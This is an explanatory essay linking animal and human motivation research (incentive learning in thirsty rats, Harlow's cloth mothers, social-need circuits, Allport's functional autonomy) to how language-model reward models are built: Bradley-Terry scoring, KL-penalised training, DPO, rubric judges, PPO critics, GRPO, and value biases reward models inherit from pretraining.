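In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) trained 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before training, half the rats had sampled the drink while thirsty and half after drinking as much water as they liked. The experimenters then tested each rat either thirsty or not, and pressing the lever no longer produced anything.

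| State when the rat first sampled the drink | State at the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The rats in the third row weren't thirsty but still worked as hard for the drink as ever. Only the rats in the last row, which had already tried the drink when they weren't thirsty, reliably worked less for it. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, the rats in the third row dropped to 77 per cent. Dickinson and Dawson had earlier found the same pattern when they switched rats from hunger to thirst. The rats preferred the lever that had delivered sugar water to the one that had delivered dry pellets, but only if they had already consumed both while thirsty.

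Byrnes suggests that delay and distance explain why the salt-starved rats needed no such lesson. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived the instant the lever withdrew. The Cambridge rats had to press a lever, walk to a food tray and push open a flap. Balleine noticed that rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but seldom went on to open the flap, so their fullness affected the last step before the food but not the earlier one.

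Byrnes retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and happily set off to find more watermelon. He felt queasy only when he got close enough to see it, and gagged when he put it in his mouth. After that, he presumably wouldn't have set out to find it again. Byrnes takes the story to mean that the brain's general estimate of value extends to distant plans, while its predictions of particular bodily reactions mostly fade within a few steps. In January 2026 he added that this was too simple, at least for people, since after the second bout of nausea just the idea of watermelon could presumably turn Dickinson's stomach.

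A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague is only an apparent counterexample. Rats that had to walk to a drink of salt water pressed the lever more as soon as they became salt-deprived, before they could retaste it. But rats whose lever had only ever produced plain water, and that had received the salt at other times, pressed just as much. On Byrnes's reading, being in the cage led the rats to expect salt, which made them keen to do something, and the lever was the obvious thing to do.

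Most adult values are more steps removed from a reward than pushing the flap was. A person who grew up short of money may keep saving hard long after the shortage ends, as the third group of rats kept pressing. The drive still determines what the money is worth to them when they spend it, but this changes how much they save only if they spend enough to notice. For values as remote from a reward as a career or a political cause, that correction could take decades or never happen.

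### Cloth, company and a census of cells

The common view also holds that the drives are few. In the 1950s, many psychologists thought that an infant loves its mother because she feeds it, which would make affection a secondary reinforcer derived from milk. Harry Harlow tested this at the University of Wisconsin.

In *Affectional responses in the infant monkey*, Harlow and Zimmerman (1959) gave infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. Some infants got their milk from the wire mother and others from the cloth one. Over 165 days, both groups clearly preferred the cloth mother. The infants fed by the wire mother did not grow fonder of it with age, even though each feeding paired it with milk. In *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959), Harlow describes frightening the infants with a drum-beating mechanical teddy bear. They overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother,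 whichever one had fed them, and this preference strengthened with time.

If milk were the only source of value, the worked example with the light and the tone would predict the reverse, so soft contact must be rewarding in itself, at least for infant rhesus monkeys. This weakens the suggestion that human babies come to value approval only because pleased adults feed them. It doesn't refute that suggestion, because a cloth cylinder can't show approval. Babies might still learn to value approval from being held.

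The loneliness circuits that Catherine Dulac's laboratory found in the mouse hypothalamus work much like those for bodily needs. In *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) identified one group of neurons that detects isolation and another that responds to reunion. In The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, Dulac compares this arrangement to the brain's "counter" for hunger, in which one set of neurons senses food and an opposing set senses its absence. Touch was important in the mouse result, which fits well with Harlow's experiments on infant monkeys and cloth surrogate mothers.

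This kind of counter must do more than start learning, because it restarts with each period of isolation. *Neural Circuits of Social and Physiological Needs* (2025), a review by Dulac's group, finds growing evidence in both people and animals that social contact is regulated much like food, water and sleep.

The census of brain cells cited earlier in support of Byrnes's theory is also evidence about the number of drives, though only indirect evidence. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compares how the number of cell types rises with the number of neurons in different brain regions. In the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, evolution has mostly added more copies of the same few types. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the number of types rises steeply with the number of neurons. The genome evidently specifies a great deal of separate machinery in those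 regions, which would be surprising if they supplied only hunger, thirst, pain and sex.

But the number of drives can't be inferred from the number of cell types, because many of the types could belong to reflexes that never reward or punish anything. Swallowing alone requires a circuit that fires dozens of head muscles in order and coordinates them with breathing to keep food out of the airway, and Chen and Macosko put the number of such stereotyped patterns in the hundreds. The count also doesn't measure how strongly a drive affects what the cortex learns, or for how long. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring their division of the brain, so their interpretation isn't independent support for his, although the cell atlases behind it are independent data.

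Stimulation experiments come closer to an inventory. Chen and Macosko list groups of cells in rodents that produce thirst, itch, nausea, hunger for air or a state like social isolation when an experimenter activates them. They also cite case studies in which electrical stimulation of the human midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. Single cases can't establish an innate drive for each of these. They do suggest that some social emotions have machinery outside the cortex, as Byrnes's theory requires. (Whether empathy has its own is a separate dispute.)

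The strength of a drive can also change during life, for instance at puberty or with a shift in dominance. Teenagers don't learn their interest in sex from the rewards of childhood. At least one major set of adult values therefore depends on a drive that has much of its effect years after learning is supposed to have taken over.

### Allport's sailor

The psychologist Gordon Allport made the best-known case for independence in 1937, when he proposed that adult motives become "functionally autonomous" of the drives that produced them, meaning that those drives no longer sustain them. One of his examples is a former sailor who may have first gone to sea to earn a living, so that the sea was a secondary reinforcer for food. He is now a wealthy banker who can eat whatever he likes, but he still longs for the sea. Allport also mentions a craftsman who can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even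 when neither his income nor anybody's praise depends on it.

The usual objection is that some other reward may be sustaining the motive. The sea offers novelty, exercise and stories to tell. The craftsman may enjoy the smoothness of the joint or imagine what his old master would think of it. If so, the motive now depends on a different reward and has not become independent. But a determined critic can always find another possible reward, so the objection can't be tested without some limit on what counts as a drive.

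The Cambridge rats suggest an intermediate explanation. The third group kept working for a drink they didn't need, which looks like a small case of functional autonomy. The lever produced nothing during the test, so no hidden reward kept them working. They were acting on an old estimate of the drink's value, and most of the surplus effort disappeared once they tasted it again. The banker's idle longing for the sea could persist in the same way, based on values he learned at twenty and has not updated since. In that case, a long voyage should end the longing unless he enjoys being at sea.

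Allport's craftsman is harder to explain like this because he does the work every day. Habit might explain him. After very many repetitions, rats keep pressing a lever even when its reward has lost its value. Byrnes's explanation is that the action itself has acquired value and the animal no longer has the outcome in mind. Such a habit is autonomous in Allport's sense, but it is inflexible, so it can't readily explain a person who fights for high standards in a new workshop with unfamiliar tools, where the old movements are no use.

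### When basic needs are met

Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and machine learning, has proposed a way for learned values to become independent without being just habits. He notes that people in rich countries are seldom hungry, cold or in danger, so their primary rewards have become sparse and offer little guidance for everyday decisions.

Millidge thinks that people then fall back on asking what they *should* do. They answer using their learned model of the world, which gets most of its ideas about "should" from the surrounding culture. A young doctor can plan an afternoon by picturing how a good doctor would spend it, without needing any primary reward in the plan. The cultural prior determines the answer because primary reward provides too little data to override it.

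On this account, culture can do more than supply plans. The regions that release dopamine also receive input from the cortex, so a learned concept such as justice could influence the signal that trains the rest of the brain. Part of the culture would then have moved from the value function into the reward function, where ordinary prediction errors can't correct it. The young songbird's memory of its tutor is a limited example of something learned becoming part of the reward function.

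Millidge suggests that the way learned reward signals generalise would explain why people's political opinions on unrelated issues come in bundles. A learned reward signal extends to concepts close to those it already rewards. If somebody approves of one policy and often hears it mentioned with another, the two move closer in their model of the world and some of the approval spreads to the second, even if the policies have no logical connection. Millidge calls the whole account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details.

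Byrnes argues that a person who is fed and warm still wants to impress their friends, and he puts that desire in the same category as eating when hungry. If he is right, comfort doesn't make primary reward sparse. An office worker may need only one lunch a day but get dozens of small signs of what colleagues think of them. Byrnes suspects that even the wish to be a better person draws heavily on the drive for status. For example, someone may like the idea of themselves studying Swahili because it would be admirable, but not do it because the studying is dull.

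In their exchange, Millidge conceded that gains in status bring primary reward, but maintained that people pursue them through abstract values. Byrnes conceded that his wish to act with integrity now motivates him somewhat even when he is certain nobody will find out, though he thinks it grew out of social drives and particular situations. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of an adult's motivation would survive if the social rewards stopped. On Millidge's account, a value can last as long as it keeps its place in the person's web of concepts. Byrnes's account suggests that in most people it would weaken or come to depend on a new audience. People who emigrate alone would make a good test if researchers could separate out the influence of the audience these emigrants still imagine.

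The evidence from mice and monkeys supports Byrnes's view that social drives exist and keep operating, though it concerns contact and company, not status. It supports him much less on the content of people's values. A drive for approval might lead one person to become a monk and another a trader, depending on what their neighbours admire. Even if the motivation stays innate throughout life, culture could still supply most of what a person tends to think about a new case.

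An evaluator that learns what to reward from other people can also go wrong. In the comments on *Human preferences as RL critic values*, one reader warned that a critic based on social approval could produce a "mutual admiration society", in which members reward one another for beliefs that nothing outside the group supports. The reader was thinking of cults, and expected them to end when they conflict with survival. Herd thought that real rewards and punishments must always have a stronger effect than imagined ones. A hunter who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat will be very hungry by evening, and the hunger lowers the value of daydreaming. Millidge similarly says that cultural roles lose their influence once they threaten basic necessities. On all three views, physical drives still limit adult values, but the limits are wide enough that a group can do itself a lot of harm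 before reaching them.

### Where people keep their refusal of heroin

Heroin is reputed to be among the strongest rewards, but most people never try it. A commenter on Herd's essay concluded from this that a person's values can't be the same thing as the activity of their critic, since heroin would strongly activate the critic.

Some of the puzzle arises because "critic" can mean either the reward circuitry or the value function, an ambiguity Singh and colleagues warned about. The reward circuitry would score heroin very highly, but the value function of someone who has never taken the drug has never received that score. It has instead generalised from years of films, warnings and perhaps a neighbour's death. A high reward can therefore coexist with a low value, just as strong salt water could have been delicious to a sodium-starved rat before the rat had learned that it was.

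The refusal might still be stored in several places. The commenter put it in the policy. Herd's explanation, that the critic scores the foreseen consequences, also needs a world model, which is the person's learned sense of which actions lead to which outcomes. If the consequences never come to mind, Herd expects the person to give in to the drug's attraction. Or the critic may have attached a low value to heroin itself, so that the word repels the person before they think about consequences.

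A guarantee of safety would help to separate these explanations for refusing heroin. Suppose a trustworthy doctor offers someone a single dose with no risk of addiction, illness or arrest. If the refusal depends on foreseen consequences, it should weaken once the person believes the doctor. If they place a low value on heroin itself, they should still feel disgusted. If the refusal is in their policy, they should say no automatically, without considering the guarantee. Something close to this happens in British hospitals, where doctors prescribe heroin for severe pain under the name diamorphine. A patient who would never touch the street drug may accept it there, which suggests that much of the refusal concerns the circumstances and their consequences rather than the substance.

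Most people probably have some of each. Herd eventually said that both the policy and the critic contain the information, and that the critic probably updates faster. The commenter's main point holds either way. Someone who examined only a person's reward circuitry would conclude that heroin is wonderful, and would badly misjudge that person's values.

Refusing heroin also prevents the experience that would make it harder to refuse. After a first dose, a large positive prediction error raises the value of heroin and of everything that led to it. The person still knows what comes later, but that knowledge may not be enough to stop them from taking it again. Robinson and Berridge extrapolate from experiments with salt, in which a change in brain state made rats crave a cue they had associated only with disgust. They think a similar state might make a drug cue more desirable than any past pleasure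 would justify, even for a person who expects to feel terrible afterwards.

Addiction treatment provides some evidence that innate circuits are still involved at this stage. Chen and Macosko point to the recent clinical success of GLP-1 drugs, which mimic a hormone that curbs appetite, in treating addiction. Hundreds of cell populations in the hypothalamus, brainstem and neighbouring regions carry the receptor for these drugs, and rodent and human studies link the receptor there to aversion, relapse and the immediate reward of drug use. But the striatum and hippocampus also carry the receptor, and in those regions it affects craving and attraction to familiar places, so the drugs may be changing learned values as well as innate drives.

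## How a reward model is made from a pretrained language model

Developers build a reward model in a known series of steps, so we can see what each step contributes to the finished model. This is harder to do for a human value such as a particular person's dislike of debt, because nobody can list the steps that produced it.

### From predicting words to giving a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. An output layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token.

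To make a reward model, developers usually keep the pretrained network and replace its output layer with what Lambert calls a small linear head. The head multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give one score. It takes as input the hidden state at the last token of the answer, which is the only hidden state computed from the whole question and answer.

The head is tiny compared with the rest of the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two new models, the smaller of which has 284 billion weights and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. A reward model built on it would start with 4,096 new weights and inherit all the others. A slight adjustment is enough to reward politeness if the inherited network already represents it. But if the network doesn't represent whether a legal citation is real, fine-tuning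 would have to build that representation from comparisons alone before the head could use it.

### Fitting the comparisons

Developers fit the scores to the labelled pairs of answers with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one, the predicted probability that a labeller makes this choice is

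$$P = \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

Training reduces the loss, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the labeller's choice. Suppose an untrained reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 0.4 and the rejected one 1.4. The gap is −1, so $P$ is only 27 per cent and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the first score and lowers the second.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the labeller's choice | Loss | Pressure to widen the gap |
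|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals $1 - P$. It is the difference between what the labeller did and what the model predicted, so it works somewhat like the prediction error in a brain. But each correction comes from a labeller's recorded choice rather than from another estimate, so there is no bootstrapping.

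Only differences between scores affect the loss. Adding 100 to every score would not change it, nor would adding 100 to the scores for recipes alone, because labellers compared recipes only with other recipes. The formula also gives each answer a single underlying strength, so a gap of 1 could mean that every labeller slightly prefers one answer, or that 73 per cent strongly prefer it and the rest strongly dislike it. Meta tried to record the strength of preferences in its Llama 2 models by requiring a wider gap where labellers felt strongly. It dropped the idea for Llama 3 because, Lambert reports, the benefit shrank as the models grew.

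Developers usually train on the comparisons only once, because a network this large can start memorising them. OpenAI had a similar problem with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Its labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each question, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled these pairs into the data as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted, so they kept all the pairs from one question together and averaged their losses.

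### A few pages of verdicts

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on a public set of about 77,000 preference pairs. By comparison, DeepSeek pretrained its latest models on more than 32 trillion tokens. If each pair is 1,000 tokens long, which is a guess, DeepSeek's pretraining text is about 400,000 times as long as the preference data.

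The verdicts alone are even smaller, because each one picks one of two answers and so carries at most one bit. 77,000 bits is less than 10 kilobytes, or three or four pages of plain text. These figures come from different projects, and a large company's private collection may be much bigger, but even a collection a hundred times the size would leave a ratio of thousands to one.

Pretraining uses thousands of times as much data as the comparisons, but that ratio doesn't measure their relative influence on the score. The comparisons come last and are the only data that train the network to give verdicts, so they can overturn a tendency from pretraining where they address it directly. The ratio matters more in cases the comparisons don't cover. There are too few comparisons to specify what to think about elegies, divorce and tax law, so the network has to generalise using concepts it already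 has. Christian and colleagues found that differences between base models persisted in the reward models built from them.

### Training the policy against the score

A policy trained only to raise its score could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to like and that no labeller ever saw. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_0$. The policy $\pi$ is trained to maximise

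$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model rarely gave. The penalty weight $\beta$ (beta) sets how many points of reward a given amount of drift costs. (Some papers, including the one by Christian and colleagues, use $\beta$ for the inverse of this weight.)

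This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of this policy, which we call $\pi^*$, the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

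The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The starting model is a prior in the strict statistical sense, and the reward serves as the evidence.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A four times as often as answer B, but the reward model scores B higher by 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the reward multiplies the odds of B over A by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.39. Those odds started at 1 to 4, so they become about 1.85 to 1.

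| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Factor in favour of B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | A ahead, 2.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.72 | A ahead, 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | B ahead, 1.85 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | B ahead, about 5,500 to 1 |

The same reward model and the same starting model can therefore produce policies with opposite tendencies, depending on $\beta$, which an engineer chose, perhaps to keep training stable. If the starting model gives A four times as often as B and $\beta$ is 0.5, B needs a reward advantage of more than $0.5 \times \log 4$, or 0.69 points, to become more likely than A. If the starting model gave B only once for every billion times it gave A, B would need an advantage of more than 10 points, even though labellers almost always agree when the gap is only 3.

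The weight also affects how closely the policy's answers match the split among labellers. A score gap of 1 corresponds to 73 per cent of labellers choosing B. If the starting model had no preference and $\beta$ were 1, the policy would also answer B 73 per cent of the time. If $\beta$ were 0.5, it would answer B 88 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 it would almost never give the minority's answer.

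### Pretraining enters twice

Taking logarithms of the solution separates the two influences on the final odds:

$$\log\frac{\pi(B|x)}{\pi(A|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(B|x)}{\pi_0(A|x)} + \frac{r(x,B) - r(x,A)}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right comes from the policy's starting model, which learned how often people write things like A and B. The second term comes from the reward model, another pretrained network, whose concepts determined how it generalised from the labellers' choices.

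If the policy and the reward model come from the same base model, they may share biases. Suppose whatever makes the policy produce A often also adds 0.3 to A's score, so that B's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7. The factor in favour of B then drops from 7.39 to 4.06, and the final odds are almost exactly even. A modest bias in the reward model has cancelled B's lead because the policy had the same bias. If the reward model had come from a different base model, the two biases might have offset each other.

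The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real training doesn't reach. Some recent projects also don't use the penalty. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, trained its policy with effectively none. Without it, the exact formula no longer applies, but the starting model still matters because it generates the first answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

The solution can also be read backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then the reward must be

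$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels out when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. Developers can therefore put the remaining log-ratio into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the labellers' choices. This method, introduced in 2023, is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning phase.

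In the example, DPO starts with both implicit scores at zero because the policy and the starting model are still identical. Training on choices of B then shifts the odds toward B. When those odds reach 1.85 to 1, the implicit score gap is $0.5 \times \log(4 \times 1.85)$, which is 1 again, and the implied share of labellers choosing B is 73 per cent.

In DPO, the policy's own network does all the generalising, because no second network scores answers that the labellers never saw. How the policy answers a new question therefore depends on how training on earlier questions changed its weights. Christian and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, one can treat any language model as a reward-trained version of any other and work out the reward that would have produced it.

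Implicit reward models tend to be worse evaluators than explicit ones. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found this consistently in models of 2 to 7 billion weights. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the gap to implicit models' heavier reliance on superficial token-level cues. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state, where two phrasings of the same point may be much alike, while an implicit one depends on the probability of the exact words.

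Razin compares two kinds of evaluator that can share the same base model, preference data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward. They still generalise differently, so the choice of how to compute the reward supplies part of the evaluator's prior.

### Judges with written criteria

Developers can also ask a language model for its verdict in words. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge or a generative reward model. In the simplest version, the judge gets a question, two answers and instructions, much as a human labeller would. One widely used prompt includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants.

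For training, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria for a single question. A language model often writes the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) prompts a model for criteria in four categories: essential facts or safety checks, important reasoning, optional extras and common pitfalls. Each criterion gets a weight.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the judge marks each criterion for a medical answer as met or not met. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for sending a patient with chest pain to hospital and 3 for asking when the pain began, and subtracts 4 for recommending a drug without a warning. An answer that sends the patient to hospital but doesn't ask when the pain began, and recommends a drug without a warning, gets 1 point out of a possible 8, so its reward is 0.125.

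How much a rubric narrows what the pretrained network has to decide depends on its wording. "Asks when the pain began" leaves little room for interpretation, but "Responds with compassion" leaves the network to apply whatever notion of compassion it picked up from its training text. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) used the same 14-billion-weight model to write the rubrics and to grade answers by them in one version of the training, though the model had a reference answer when it wrote them. Unlike 4,096 weights, a rubric can be read and checked by a person, but that person still has to trust how the network interprets the criteria.

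DeepSeek has gone furthest in this direction among the developers that describe their methods in detail. In 2024 it was already using DeepSeek-V3 to judge open-ended answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's average score as 87.0 per cent on RewardBench, a test of agreement with known preferences, and 89.6 per cent when it took the majority of six votes. For DeepSeek-V4, the company dropped conventional reward models with a single-score head. Automatic checks supply the reward for tasks with checkable results. For other tasks, the policy network itself judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek says this needs only minimal human annotation.

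In that design, pretraining influences both the tendency to write A and the evaluation of A through the same network, so the evaluator changes as the policy learns. DeepSeek trained specialist models for different domains this way, then trained the final model to imitate them. The rewards therefore affect the final model indirectly.

One company's choice doesn't show that the single-score reward model is obsolete. In 2026, Christian and colleagues still described reward models as central to alignment, and they had ten leading open ones to study. Lambert writes in his textbook that generative judges tend to do worse than ordinary reward models on tests of evaluators, although by DeepSeek's own figures its judge matches the best closed models of 2024. The evidence from 2026 better supports a mixture of methods, with automatic checks where they work and either a trained scorer or a judge with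 a rubric elsewhere.

### The critic in PPO

These evaluators usually score a finished answer, which may be thousands of tokens long. A single score does little to show which sentence was at fault.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, the standard algorithm in early training from human feedback, deals with this by adding a critic, which estimates at every token the score that the finished answer will get. Its changes of estimate supply the same $\delta$ that passed value from the meal to the letter. If the critic expects a final score of 0.6 before a sentence and 0.3 after it, $\delta$ is −0.3, and training makes such sentences less likely. PPO adds up these errors over the rest of the answer:

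$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The advantage, $\hat A_t$, measures how much better than expected the response turned out from token $t$ onwards. The setting $\lambda$ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. A low value gives heavy weight to the critic's intermediate estimates, which reduces noise but carries over the critic's mistakes. If $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the intermediate estimates cancel out, and the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate at token $t$.

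A critic is very similar in structure to a reward model. The critic in *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026), for example, is also a linear head on a language model's hidden states. But the reward model learns from labellers' comparisons and is fixed before reinforcement learning begins, whereas the critic keeps learning from the rewards that the current policy receives.

The critic also inherits from pretraining. OpenAI started InstructGPT's critic from its reward model. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) started theirs from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. They froze its attention layers, which relate one token to another, on the hypothesis that pretraining had already made them good enough. A new critic's estimates are poor, so developers often train it for a while before using it to train the policy,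 as Zhou and colleagues did for 30 steps.

### Why GRPO drops it

A critic is usually a second network as large as the policy, so it roughly doubles the memory needed for training. Its errors can also wreck the policy. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with several earlier versions of PPO on coding, mathematics and search, and each earlier version collapsed on at least one task.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, replaces the critic with a simple comparison. The policy answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

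$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in the best answer gets an advantage of 1.41, including the tokens in any bad sentence it contains. If all four answers get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them.

Wei, Pu and colleagues report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek used GRPO to train its R1 reasoning model. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) lists systems from DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax that had no value network.

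Sutskever was therefore describing common practice when he told Patel in November 2025 that value functions "don't play a very prominent role in the things people do." He expected that to change. He thought that anything people can do with a value function they can also do without one, only more slowly.

A year later, his description needs qualifying. Hou and colleagues' method, which uses a critic and only one answer per question, was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion weights. In their tests on a smaller model, it solved 29.8 per cent of the problems in a software engineering benchmark, against 27.0 per cent for an improved GRPO. It doesn't have to wait for the slowest answer in a group, which helps when an AI agent may work on one task for hundreds of turns. But part of the gain depends on pretraining the critic extensively, and that critic is not public. *Li²SAO*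 (2026) reproduced the method without that pretrained critic and found that GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning, while the critic-based method still did better on tasks with many turns.

Wei and colleagues ran more than 1,200 training runs to find out when a critic is worth having. For agents working at the command line, PPO, which uses a critic, beat GRPO, which doesn't, by up to 5.9 points when each update used 128 or 512 attempts. At 2,048 attempts, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO needed 18 to 29 per cent less computing. A critic is therefore worth having when attempts are scarce or take a lot of computing, as is increasingly the case in long tasks.

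Methods without a critic are still in use, however. DeepSeek-V4 used GRPO, and *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method from the chipmaker NVIDIA that uses one answer per question and no critic. It compares each reward with the average across the whole batch. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), by contrast, presents a critic that matched or beat group comparisons, including on rewards from rubrics. That critic was given the rubric during training, but the policy was not.

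A critic can replace the reward model. In *Unlocking the Critic*, researchers trained a critic on mathematics in the usual way, froze it, and used its estimates as the only reward. The policy at first did better than with the real reward, but then lost that gain.

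## What reward models inherit from pretraining

A group based mainly at Oxford compared reward models built on different base models, mostly Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, to find out how much a reward model's preferences come from its base model.

### One word for the greatest thing ever

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score responses to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a response, about 256,000 tokens for each Gemma-based model and 128,000 for each Llama-based one.

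Two of the ten models came from the same developer, who trained both on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to forms of "love", followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". It also scored "sonder" highly, a word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based one ranked "freedom" first and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". It still ranked "LOVE" fourth, so the two models differed mainly in emphasis.

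Pretraining also left a bias toward common words, which tended to score higher than rare ones. Frequency still raised scores after adjusting for how positive each word is, in five of the ten models on the "greatest thing" question and in eight of ten on the question about the worst thing. Favouring common words helps a network predict text but has no obvious use in judging answers.

Across all ten reward models, the base model accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in how similarly they ranked tokens. But when the analysis included each reward model's RewardBench rank, the base model explained very little additional variation. The three highest-ranked reward models were all built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, so the effects of quality and base model were hard to separate.

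### Agency and communion

In the 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. This time they scored only words that psychologists had already sorted by the value they express. One list of 263 words covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with other people ("friends", "love"). A second list of 2,040 words covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

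When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. A general bias toward a word like "success" would have raised its score in both cases, so the reversal is decent evidence that the scores track something like a value.

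The effect size, Cohen's $d$, was 0.40 to 0.43, so the two families overlap a great deal. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them. If the spreads are bell-shaped, a ranking drawn at random from the family with the higher average would be higher than one drawn from the other family about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

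The difference is clearer among the top-ranked tokens, which matter most when a policy is trained. For Gemma-based models, the ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, they included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The results for the second word list were less consistent. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a general tendency to rank certain words highly.

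### The trail back to the base models

Gemma and Llama differed in the same way when given the same questions with no reward model involved. In a ranking by probability of 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies, Llama again put agency words higher and Gemma put communion words higher. As before, the pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

They ran this test on two versions of each base model, one that had only been pretrained and one that was also instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. Both versions showed the pattern, so the difference can't have come only from how Meta and Google tuned their models.

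Next they compared the two base models over the whole shared vocabulary. As with direct preference optimisation, the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities can serve as an implicit reward. The raw ratio is a poor guide, though, because it can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

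$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

If one model gives a word a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.6, the log ratio is 1.79 and the weighted score is 0.63. If the probabilities are one in a trillion and one in a hundred million, the log ratio is much larger, at 9.21, but the weighted score is practically zero.

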